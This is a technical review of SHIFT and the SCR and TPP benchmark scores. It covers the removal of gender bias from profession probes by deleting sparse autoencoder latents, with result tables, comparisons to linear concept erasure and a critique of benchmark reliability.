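### Ranking latents with integrated gradients

Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on Pythia-70M's token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. In each layer, they trained three more, on the output of the attention part (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP part (which processes each token separately) and the residual stream. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and was trained on about two billion tokens of The Pile, a public collection of texts.

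Deleting hundreds of thousands of latents one at a time would take too long, so SHIFT estimates their effects. Let $m$ be the classifier's loss on a biography, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right profession. Let $f$ be a latent's strength at one token. The latent's exact effect is the change in loss from setting that strength to zero:

$$\text{IE}=m(\text{strength }0)-m(\text{strength }f)$$

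A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the latent. The quickest estimate multiplies the gradient of the loss at the latent's current strength, $f$, by the change in strength, $0-f$. One backward pass gives this estimate for all latents at once.

This estimate can be badly wrong when the classifier is already confident. As an invented example, suppose the classifier's score for the right profession is $4f$, where $f$ is the latent's strength, and $f = 1$. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-4f})$, so deleting the latent raises it from 0.02 to 0.69, an increase of 0.67. But the loss curve is nearly flat at $f = 1$, so the gradient there gives an estimated rise of only 0.07.

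Integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues used, averages the gradient over ten strengths between zero and the actual one:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\right|_{\text{strength }=\,kf/10}\times(0-f)$$

In the invented case, this gives 0.77, which is slightly too high but much closer than 0.07. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on a grammar task. The single gradient was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate.

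They summed each latent's estimates over the tokens of each biography, then averaged the sums over biographies to get one number per latent. They kept the 67 latents whose average was above 0.1 in absolute value.

The ranking cannot separate gender from profession. On the ambiguous set, a latent for "she" lowers the loss just as a latent for "nurse" does, because both predict the label, so someone has to decide which of the 67 latents a profession classifier should use.

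### Judging the 67 latents

Marks and colleagues inspected each latent themselves, looking at the passages from The Pile on which it fires most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is removed. Many of the latents fire on gendered pronouns or names. A few relate to the professions, including one that fires on passages about science and academia. The researchers judged 55 latents irrelevant to the task and kept the other 12.

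This step needs no further labels, but it does use outside information. The SAEs learned from text in which many women are not nurses, so "female" and "nursing" could become separate latents. The person choosing which latents to delete also knows that being a woman is not part of a nurse's job, and a classifier could not learn this from the ambiguous set.

The latents for this task were unusually easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers to rate the interpretability of parts of the model from 0 to 100. The 30 latents with the largest effects on the profession classifier scored 81.5 on average, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons (single coordinates of the model's activations). The raters were machine learning researchers from an online AI safety group, so other people might find latents harder to interpret. The task may also have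 raised the score, since a latent that fires on "she" is especially easy to interpret.

Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT can remove an unwanted signal that nobody knew about in advance. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the people who judged the latents had built the ambiguous set around gender and knew what to look for. The list had so many pronoun latents that a reader who didn't know would probably have noticed the problem too, so a subtler signal would be a harder test. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that different readers may label the same latent differently.

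### Results on Pythia-70M

All figures are percentages on the balanced set. A gender accuracy of 50% is ideal because it means the predictions are unrelated to gender.

| Method | Used in addition to the ambiguous set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | Nothing | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Deleting random latents | SAEs | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 20 keywords about the professions | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
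| SHIFT | SAEs, human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | SAEs, human judgement | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | Gender labels on the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | SAEs, gender labels on the balanced set | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | Profession labels on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Deleting 55 random latents changed almost nothing, so SHIFT's gains come from the choice of latents. This is a weak control, though, since most latents are inactive on most texts.

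Concept bottleneck probing is the only competing method that follows the same rules as SHIFT. It uses 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". Marks and colleagues took the model's activation for each keyword and subtracted the average over all the keywords to get a vector $c_i$. They then represented each biography by its cosine similarities to these 20 vectors and trained a probe on those similarities alone, using the ambiguous set. The probe can use gender only if the similarities contain information about it. They do contain some, perhaps because the model's activation for "nurse" partly encodes female gender.

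A skyline is a reference result that uses labels the tested method isn't allowed to use. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the 55 of the same 67 latents with the largest effects on gender accuracy. SHIFT's human judges, who didn't have those labels, matched the skyline on both profession and gender accuracy.

SHIFT's lead over the feature skyline in worst-group accuracy, 76.0% against 62.9%, is less trustworthy. If the groups are equal in size, the feature skyline's other two figures imply that male nurses and female professors average 84.2%. If one of these groups scored 62.9%, the other would have to score 105.5%, so at least one number in that row must be wrong or come from a different run. A skyline is not an upper limit in any case, because the latents that matter most for gender are not necessarily the best ones to delete for profession accuracy.

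The neuron skyline again uses gender labels from the balanced set, this time to choose 55 neurons and set them to their average values. It does much worse than SHIFT because the neurons that carry the most gender information also help to identify professions. Marks and colleagues had planned to let people choose neurons as well, but gave up because almost none made sense to them. This is good evidence for preferring latents to neurons, but it isn't evidence about linear erasure, which can remove any direction, not just single coordinates.

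### Why retraining on biased data helps

Step 4 raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 89.0% and brought gender accuracy even closer to 50%, even though it retrains the probe on the same data that made it biased. Training did little to make the original probe use information about professions, because pronouns were enough to separate the two groups. Once the pronoun signal is gone, a new probe must separate male professors from female nurses by something else, and their work is the most obvious candidate.

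The retrained probe could still have used any remaining gender information, since gender predicts every label in the ambiguous set. Its gender accuracy of 52.0% shows that this information was harder to use than the profession signal, but not that a probe could no longer detect gender. Marks and colleagues did not train a new probe to predict gender from the edited activations on balanced data, as the LEACE experiments did.

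On their website, Marks and colleagues say SHIFT performs as well as training on balanced data. This is true of overall accuracy (93.1% for SHIFT and 93.0% for balanced training), but balanced training is 2.9 percentage points more accurate on the worst group.

In the published version of their paper, Marks and colleagues extended the experiment to Gemma-2-2B, where retraining mattered even more. They found 46 influential latents and deleted 43.

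| Method on Gemma-2-2B | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Without retraining, SHIFT almost removed the link with gender but left the probe wrong about a quarter of the time. The formulas for $A$ and $B$ imply that the probe was 50% accurate on one of the two groups that defy the stereotype and about 99% accurate on the other, so it had started to favour one profession regardless of gender. This is presumably because removing 43 latents shifted the scores but not the cut-off. Retraining the probe sets a new cut-off as well as new weights.

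Concept bottleneck probing looks surprisingly good here. It beats SHIFT without retraining by 14 points and trails SHIFT with retraining by about five. The comparison with the retrained version is fairer, because concept bottleneck probing always trains a new probe. Even so, the method achieved most of the improvement on Gemma using 20 keywords, without an SAE or anyone reading latents.

Marks and colleagues broke their rule against using the balanced set once, to choose a layer of Gemma. Probes on many layers were equally accurate on the ambiguous set, so the team chose layer 22, where the probe did worst on the balanced set. This left SHIFT the most room for improvement, and a user who picked another layer might have started with a less biased probe.

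### What happens when the dictionary lacks latents

SHIFT can only delete gender information that the SAEs have captured. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) studied how much this matters, with the same biographies and model. They used a search system to pick eight million tokens from The Pile for their similarity to five of the biographies, then fine-tuned ordinary SAEs on those tokens. The specialised SAEs had 908 latents that fired above a small threshold on this kind of text, compared with 602 for the ordinary ones.

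Muhamed and colleagues report that, before retraining, the specialised SAEs gave 90.2% profession accuracy and 88.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for ordinary SAEs. They chose the latents automatically, ranking them with gender labels from the balanced set, trying deletions of 1 to 200, and keeping the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. Their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by having a person choose the latents. If they reused those figures, the 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy comes partly from a selection rule that isn't allowed in SHIFT.

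The worst-group accuracy of 88.5% also looks slightly too high, since a profession accuracy of 90.2% and a gender accuracy of 53.4% imply at most 86.8% with groups of equal size. After retraining, the specialised SAEs' advantage in the worst group was only half a point (89.5% against 89.0%).

In a second, more informative experiment, Muhamed and colleagues kept only the first 4,096 of each SAE's 32,768 latents, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many of the relevant ones. Deleting latents from this smaller dictionary left gender accuracy at 68.2% and worst-group accuracy at 48.6%. Retraining the classifier did not help, and gender accuracy was then 68.8%. When they fine-tuned the small dictionary on the retrieved text, deletion followed by retraining gave 93.2% profession accuracy, 52.1% gender accuracy and 88.5% worst-group accuracy.

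Retraining on biased data is therefore safe only after the deletions have removed most of the usable gender signal. Otherwise the new probe learns gender again, and someone who has only the ambiguous set can't detect this, because a probe that uses gender scores very well on that set.

### Why LEACE fails on the ambiguous set

The gender and profession labels coincide in the ambiguous set, so LEACE erases both there. No linear probe trained on the edited set can then predict profession better than a constant guess. R-LACE and INLP also erase both if they run until no linear probe can predict gender.

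One might hope that the edit only hides the profession signal on the ambiguous set, and that some of it survives for people on the balanced set. To see what survives, let $y$ be 1 for nurses and 0 for professors, and let $z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. Suppose that being a nurse shifts the mean activation by a vector $p$, that being a woman shifts it by $g$, and that the two shifts simply add up. In the ambiguous set they always occur together, so the difference in means is $p+g$. A linear eraser with matrix $M$ must satisfy $M(p+g)=0$, which makes $Mg$ equal to $-Mp$. After the edit, a person's shift is

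$$M(y\,p+z\,g)=(y-z)\,Mp$$

What survives is the difference between profession and gender. Here is an invented example with $g=(2,0)$ and $p=(0,2)$, in which the edit projects out the direction $(1,1)$:

| Group | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Male professors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurses | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurses | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Female professors | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |

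Male professors and female nurses now have the same mean. Even if the groups had no spread around their means, a linear classifier could get at most three of the four groups right. To do that, it would have to label $(-1,1)$ as nurses, which it can't learn from the ambiguous set because everyone in that set has moved to $(0,0)$.

Erasing a little less doesn't solve the problem, because the ambiguous set determines only the sum $p+g$. Any split of that sum into a gender part and a profession part would fit the data equally well. SHIFT avoids this problem by having a person make the split, using latents learned from other text.

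### A gender direction from other text

Linear methods can avoid the problem in the same way. *Bias in Bios* also has gender labels for its other 26 professions, so one could take the difference between the women's and the men's mean activations within each of these professions, average the differences, and remove the resulting direction from the activations for the nurse and professor biographies. One could also swap "she" and "he" in the biographies of the ambiguous set and measure how the activations change, which requires a list of word pairs but no new biographies.

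If this gave the correct direction $g$, projecting it out would leave the part of $p$ perpendicular to $g$, and a probe retrained on the ambiguous set could rely only on profession. This would be the linear counterpart of SHIFT with retraining.

LEACE might not work so well in practice, because its guarantee holds only for the data it is fitted on, and the difference between male and female lawyers may not match the difference between male professors and female nurses. Any leftover gender signal would still predict every label in the ambiguous set, so the retrained probe could use it. SHIFT runs the same risk if the person inspecting the latents misses some that encode gender, or if the dictionary lacks them. Finding out which method leaves less gender signal would take an experiment.

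Marks and colleagues did not run a linear-erasure baseline, because their rules forbid any labelled data beyond the ambiguous set. None appears in their results table or in their appendices on the classifier experiments, and they cite INLP and LEACE among the methods that need data in which gender and profession vary separately. The rules do allow two billion tokens of outside text, a human reader and, for concept bottleneck probing, a list of keywords about the professions. Allowing a list of gendered words for linear erasure doesn't seem like a much bigger concession.

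SHIFT keeps its advantage when nobody suspects that the classifier relies on gender. But someone could combine the two methods by reading the latents to discover this reliance and then removing gender with a direction fitted on other text.

### Ten latents or a list of words

A 2025 replication raised the more basic objection that separating gender from profession in these biographies is too easy a test to show that SAEs are useful. An SAE that only recognised individual words would pass it.

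Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues deleted from Pythia-70M, ten belong to the SAE for the token embeddings. The replicators deleted these ten and the other 45 in separate tests, repeating a result that Karvonen and colleagues reported in an appendix. Neither row includes retraining.

| Latents deleted | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
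| The 45 others | 84 | 58.5 |

Deleting only the ten embedding latents achieves about nine tenths of SHIFT's improvement on both measures. At the embedding layer, the model has not yet combined information from different words, so a token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. Deleting an embedding latent therefore amounts to making a fixed change to the vectors for certain words.

Deleting the words themselves should then work about as well. The replicators removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a probe on the ambiguous set, using layer 1 of Pythia-70M. This method doesn't require an SAE or anyone to rank and read latents, and its probe reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining (93.1% and 89.0%).

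This comparison depends on the layer. On layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had their probe, word deletion gave only 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. First names and words like "husband" were still in the text, and the later layers may have made that gender information easier for a probe to use. Someone with only the ambiguous set would also have had no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better. Still, a user who wants a fair classifier can use any layer, and word deletion matches SHIFT on at least one.

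The replicators then did without the language model's layers altogether. For a different model, they averaged the token embeddings of each biography and trained a probe on that average. If a text has $T$ tokens, token $v$ occurs $n_v$ times and its embedding is $e_v$, the probe's score is

$$w\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v\,e_v+c=\sum_v\frac{n_v}{T}\,(w\cdot e_v)+c$$

The probe is a weighted word count that ignores word order and context. It reached 92.7% on the balanced set after training on the ambiguous set with the gendered words removed. An oracle trained on balanced data with those words left in reached 89%, though the replicators note that this comparison used a single random seed. The same approach worked less well with Pythia's embeddings.

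Telling nurses from professors hardly requires a language model, and most of the gender signal comes from a few very common words. This is less true of the full dataset, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting such words narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The two-profession test is easier because nurses and professors write about very different work, so a probe can tell them apart with little use of the remaining gender cues.

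The replicators blame the dataset and say their results don't mean SHIFT is a bad method. They note that later work has applied similar methods to more complex datasets with promising results, although they consider those settings artificial too. They thank Marks and his co-author Can Rager, among others, for feedback.

They worked mainly with Pythia-70M but expect the criticism to apply to Gemma-2-2B too. That is likely for word deletion, since the biographies are the same. The embedding result applies less directly, because Marks and colleagues used no embedding SAE for Gemma. Every latent they deleted in Gemma came from a later part of the model, and SHIFT with retraining still came within 0.2 points of the oracle in the worst group. Some of those latents may do little more than detect words, though.

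The replicators would be more impressed if SHIFT improved a classifier that depends on something no word list can capture, such as whether a model's answer is deceptive. They also want SHIFT to beat word deletion and linear probes by enough to justify training SAEs.

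## Scoring latent deletion automatically on biased classifiers

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of latents, so it is too slow for comparing many SAEs. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues adapted it into two scores that a program can compute in seconds from stored activations: spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). A year later, Karvonen and colleagues included both in SAEBench, a set of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. SCR was designed to compare SAEs with one another, which limits what its scores can show about how SAEs compare with linear erasure.

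### The SCR formula

SCR begins as SHIFT does, with a linear probe trained on an ambiguous set such as male professors and female nurses. A program then picks a fixed number of latents and sets them to zero. Without retraining the probe, it measures how often the probe predicts the right profession on the balanced set. The score is

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

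Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession, without the gender bias. A score of 0 means the deletion left the biased probe's accuracy unchanged, and 1 means the probe became as accurate as the oracle. The score is negative if the deletion made the probe less accurate.

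For SHIFT on Pythia-70M, the formula gives

$$\frac{88.5-61.9}{93.0-61.9}=0.86$$

so deleting the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues chose closed 86% of the gap. On Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives SHIFT only 0.30 before retraining.

SCR counts only correct predictions of profession, so it can be low even if the deletion has removed all of gender's influence on the probe. For example, a biased probe might add 2 to its score if someone is a nurse and 4 if someone is a woman, and predict "nurse" when the score is above 3.

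| Group | Original score | Latents for women deleted | Gender moved to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Female professors | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Male nurses | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Female nurses | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Groups classified correctly | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Deleting the latents for women gives women the same scores as men. The probe no longer depends on gender, but it now classifies everyone as a professor, so its accuracy stays at 50% and SCR is 0. Moving everyone to the midpoint between women and men also removes gender's influence, but the probe then classifies all four groups correctly, so SCR is 1.

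LEACE makes the second kind of edit when fitted on balanced data, because it leaves the overall mean unchanged. ACE does too if its neutral value is the midpoint. Latent deletion could do the same if the dictionary had latents for men that lowered the score by a similar amount, and the program deleted those too. A misplaced cut-off of this kind is probably why SHIFT scores so low on Gemma before retraining.

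### Choosing latents with the attribution score

To decide which latents to delete, Karvonen and colleagues gave each one an attribution score. Let $w$ be the weights of a probe for gender, $v_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $\bar f_i$ the latent's average strength over a group of texts. The attribution score is

$$I_i=(v_i\cdot w)\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{women}}-\bar f_i^{\,\text{men}}\right)$$

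A latent's attribution score is the product of two factors. The first is how far one unit of the latent moves the probe's score, and the second is how much more strongly the latent fires on women's texts than on men's. Suppose a latent for "she" moves the probe's score by 0.5 per unit and has an average strength of 2 for women and 0.2 for men. Its attribution score is 0.5 × (2 − 0.2) = 0.9. A latent for commas might move the probe's score just as far per unit, but if it fires equally on both groups, its attribution score is zero.

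SHIFT had to estimate effects with gradients because many of its SAEs sat several layers before the probe. Here the SAE and the probe use the same layer, and the probe is linear, so $I_i$ is exactly what latent $i$ contributes to the difference between the women's and the men's average probe scores. Added up over all latents, the attribution scores give

$$\sum_i I_i=w\cdot\left(\hat\mu_{\text{women}}-\hat\mu_{\text{men}}\right)$$

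where $\hat\mu$ is a group's mean after the SAE has reconstructed the activations. The sum is therefore the difference in means as the probe measures it. Linear erasure removes the whole difference in one step, while SCR deletes the few latents that contribute most to it.

The 2024 paper ranked latents in two ways. The first method ranked them by their effect on the biased probe and used a language model to discard those related to profession. The second ranked them by their effect on a separate gender probe. SAEBench uses only the second method.

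That probe needs the same labelled texts as a linear eraser, so SAEBench's version of SCR gives up SHIFT's main advantage over linear methods.

SAEBench also adds the reconstruction error back after the deletion, so the biased probe can still use any gender information in it.

### What the language-model judge added

The judge in the 2024 paper was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, it received the five passages from 10,000 random web texts on which the latent fired most strongly, and the five tokens that the latent made most likely. It rated how closely the latent was related to each concept from 0 to 4. The judge often gave a 0 to latents that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as a relation.

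They refined the instructions by comparing the judge's ratings with their own on 60 examples. Afterwards, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. That is moderate agreement at best, and it may be an overestimate if they measured it on the same 60 examples.

The judge made little difference to the comparison between SAEs. SCR scores with and without it correlated at 0.81, and TPP scores at 0.88. The judge also found most of the latents chosen with a gender probe to be interpretable. SAEBench dropped it to save money and avoid its possible biases.

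The judge mattered in one case. Without it, an SAE with random, untrained weights got a fairly good TPP score on Gemma-2-2B. About 9,000 of this SAE's latents were active at once, although each Gemma activation has only 2,304 numbers. Karvonen and colleagues attributed the score to this density. As training made the SAE sparser, the results with and without the judge began to agree.

### What the biased probes had learned

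The Gemma-2-2B probes had mostly learned profession, so Karvonen and colleagues deleted profession latents for that model. The table shows their best results on balanced data with any of their SAEs.

| Model and professions | Latents deleted | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | Gender | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | Gender | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
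| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | Profession | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | Profession | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

On Pythia-70M, the deletion debiased the classifier, as a developer would want. On Gemma-2-2B, a successful deletion turned a profession classifier into a gender classifier, which is the reverse of debiasing, though it is good evidence that the SAEs represent profession and gender with different latents. SAEBench's description of SCR allows for either direction, so a high score on Gemma does not necessarily mean that the deletion removed gender.

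The amount of bias also depends on how the researchers train the probe. With a large batch size (the number of texts the probe processes before each update of its weights), the Gemma probe's gender accuracy stayed below 55%, so there was hardly any gender bias to remove. The researchers reduced the batch size to 16 to get a more even mixture of the two attributes, and chose pairs of classes for which the probe reached at least 60% on both. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, which can't distinguish between SAEs if there is no bias to remove. But a developer who trained the Gemma probe differently might not have had this bias.

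Four of SAEBench's eight SCR tasks involve gender. They use *Bias in Bios*, with the two profession pairs in the table plus surgeon/psychologist and attorney/teacher. The other four use Amazon reviews, where the task is to distinguish product categories, such as books and CDs, and the spurious signal is whether the review is positive. An overall SCR score combines both kinds of task.

### Targeted probe perturbation

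SCR needs texts with two labels that an experimenter can make coincide. TPP requires only one set of classes. The program trains a probe for each class, deletes the latents with the highest attribution scores for class $i$, and measures how far the accuracy of each class $j$'s probe falls. If $D_{ij}$ is that fall, SAEBench's score is

$$\text{TPP}=\operatorname{mean}_{i=j}D_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}D_{ij}$$

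If deleting the "dentist" latents costs the dentist probe 25 points and the other probes 3 points on average, that class contributes 0.22.

The classes in SAEBench are five professions, such as accountant and filmmaker, and five Amazon product categories. TPP therefore tests whether an SAE separates these classes, and has little direct bearing on removing gender.

TPP also gave an odd result in one of SAEBench's checks. Karvonen and colleagues trained some SAEs on Pythia-1B and others on a copy of the model with random weights. SCR was higher for the trained model, as one would hope, but TPP was higher for the random one. They caution that the comparison is misleading because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

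### Architecture, sparsity and the number of latents

In the 2024 experiments on Pythia-70M, the design of the SAE mattered more than the number of SAEs. The biased probe predicted profession with 59% accuracy. Deleting gender latents raised this to 88% with a set of basic SAEs like the one used for SHIFT, which covered the embeddings and the first five layers, and to 90% with a single TopK SAE on one layer. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, instead of penalising their total strength.

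SAEBench compared seven designs on Gemma-2-2B, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. The basic design had the lowest SCR scores, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, had the highest. Each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activation by itself, so the first latents tend to stay general. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs beat the other designs by 30–40% on SCR and on a test for feature absorption. The SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, which they attribute to the smaller model capturing professions and demographics less well.

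Larger dictionaries generally did worse on SCR, except for the Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers suspect that a broad latent such as "female" splits into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows, so deleting the same number of latents removes less of the concept. Most designs still did worse when the researchers varied the number deleted, which suggests that the drop isn't simply due to a fixed number of latents being a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

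Scores also depend on how many latents are active per token. In the 2024 experiments, SCR on Gemma peaked between 20 and 100 active latents, and in SAEBench it was also best at moderate values. TPP scores were highest above 400.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports exact SCR scores, averaged over five runs, for four publicly available SAEs. Two of these SAEs are from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

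| Model and number of latents in the SAE | 2 deleted | 10 deleted | 50 deleted | 100 deleted | 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | 0.048 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | 0.132 | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 | 0.064 | 0.128 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |

The best score in the table closes 41% of the gap to the oracle, less than half of what SHIFT achieved on Pythia-70M. The smaller Gemma dictionary does better than the larger one after ten deletions, as the splitting hypothesis predicts. Its score also peaks after fewer deletions, and deleting 500 of its latents is worse than deleting 50, presumably because the additional latents contain information about the task.

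### The comparison with linear erasure is missing

There seems to be no published test of LEACE, INLP, R-LACE or a single probe direction on SCR's biased classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues cite all three erasure methods but say they wanted to measure progress in SAEs, not to improve on concept erasure. The SAEBench paper acknowledges that baselines outperform SAEs on several of its tasks, which it keeps for variety. That remark is about the whole suite, not SCR specifically.

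SAEBench's closest equivalent to a linear baseline uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The researchers computed the components from 200 million activations and treated each one as a latent. Setting a component to zero moves every activation to its average along that direction, so this is a linear edit similar to projection. But the components aren't fitted to gender, which may be spread over many of them. The SAEBench charts include this baseline, but the paper's discussion of SCR doesn't give a number for it.

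Marks and colleagues used the same kind of biased probe, so their results can fill part of the gap. The table shows their accuracies converted to the SCR scale.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, without retraining | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.82 |

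Only concept bottleneck probing trains a new probe, which gives it an advantage over the other three.

A linear baseline would require no new data. The program already has gender labels for its gender probe, so it could fit LEACE on the same texts, apply the edit to the balanced set and run the unchanged biased probe on the result. This gives a perfect score in the invented example with four groups. The score may be lower on real activations, because the gender direction may differ between professions and removing it may also remove some of the profession signal that the probe uses. Still, latent deletion closes less than half of the gap, so a linear eraser could do much better.

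### The 2026 reliability audit

In May 2026, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which audits six SAEBench tests and recommends that researchers avoid both SCR and TPP.

Part of the audit measured reseed noise, which is how much the same SAE's score varies across runs with different random choices. On the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, SCR with ten deletions averaged 0.174 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.008. With 500 deletions it averaged 0.351, with a standard deviation of 0.022.

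Most researchers test each SAE once, so the audit works out how large a difference between two single scores must be before it means anything. If $s$ is the standard deviation from the five runs, the 95% threshold is

$$t_{0.025,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ accounts for noise in both scores, and the $t$ value accounts for estimating $s$ from only five runs. The threshold for SCR is 0.031 with ten deletions and 0.086 with 500. TPP does much worse. With ten deletions, its average score is 0.025 and its threshold is about 0.04, so the noise can be larger than the score.

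Reseed noise does not cast doubt on whether deleting latents helps, since an average of 0.174 is more than twenty standard deviations above zero. But it does make similar SAEs hard to rank. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and with ten deletions a different variant came first each time. According to the audit, this would happen about 38% of the time by chance, but the variants also accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores.

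Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and measured SCR during training. With ten deletions, SCR fell for two of the four as training went on, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 50 or more deletions, it fell for all four. Chanin takes this as a sign of a bad metric, because an untrained SAE should not score higher than a trained one.

That conclusion goes too far for SCR. The audit measured these slopes only after the first 100 million tokens, and in another of its experiments an SAE with random weights scored −0.002, compared with 0.208 for the trained one. SCR seems to rise steeply early in training and then drift down. The later fall might even be real if longer training splits gender over more latents. Deleting ten latents would then remove less of the gender information, even if the SAE had become a better description of the model's activations.

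**Synthetic data with known features.** The audit's strongest evidence against SCR comes from *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial dataset that Chanin helped create. Its activations are sums of 16,384 known directions, so one can check whether an SAE has found them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the dataset and ranked them twice, once by how closely their directions matched the true ones and once by SCR. He then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

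| Latents deleted | Rank correlation between SCR and the match with the true directions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

SCR is a fair guide to SAE quality with ten latents deleted, but with 50 or more, the better SAEs tend to score worse. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

One likely reason is that the program always deletes ten latents. The unwanted signal in these tasks consists of one or two true directions, so with a perfect dictionary, one or two deletions are enough to remove it. The program still deletes eight or nine other latents, some of which may matter for the task. In a worse dictionary, where the signal is spread over many latents, ten deletions do less harm. Someone debiasing a real classifier could avoid this problem by stopping when accuracy stops improving,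 provided they had balanced data to measure it on.

In the audit, the correlation with ten deletions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fired. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so the range is weak evidence of a real difference.

SCR held up well in some respects. It was better than most of the other tests at separating SAEs of very different designs. Its score also dropped to zero when Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE's latents. Two tests based on sparse probing did not detect this fault because they use only how strongly the latents activate.

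### Claims that rest on SCR

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs is probably larger than the noise. The 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE had an average score of 0.263 with 20 deletions. A 30% margin on a score of that size is about 0.08, more than twice the threshold, and SAEBench found the advantage over a range of sparsities. It is less clear whether Matryoshka SAEs represent gender more faithfully or only put more of it into the first few latents, though the latter would be enough for debiasing.

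Smaller improvements are harder to trust. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method beats the standard one on SCR at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard method is marginally better when few latents are active, and the new method is better when more are. The consistent result on Pythia is stronger evidence than the marginal difference on Gemma, which might vanish in a second run. *AdaptiveK* (2025) compares SAEs by SCR with 10 and 20 deletions, after training each on 250,000 tokens, compared with 500 million in SAEBench. If SCR changes direction during training, a ranking this early may not hold later.

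Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine several SAEs into one larger dictionary and report that it removes spurious correlations better than their main baseline, a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble. SAEBench found that most SAE designs score lower on spurious correlation removal (SCR) as they get larger, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from a weak baseline. Gadgil, Lin and Lee also claim an advantage over a single smaller SAE, and this objection does not apply to that comparison.

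All of these papers use SCR to compare SAEs with each other, so even a perfectly reliable score would not show whether any SAE removes gender better than LEACE.

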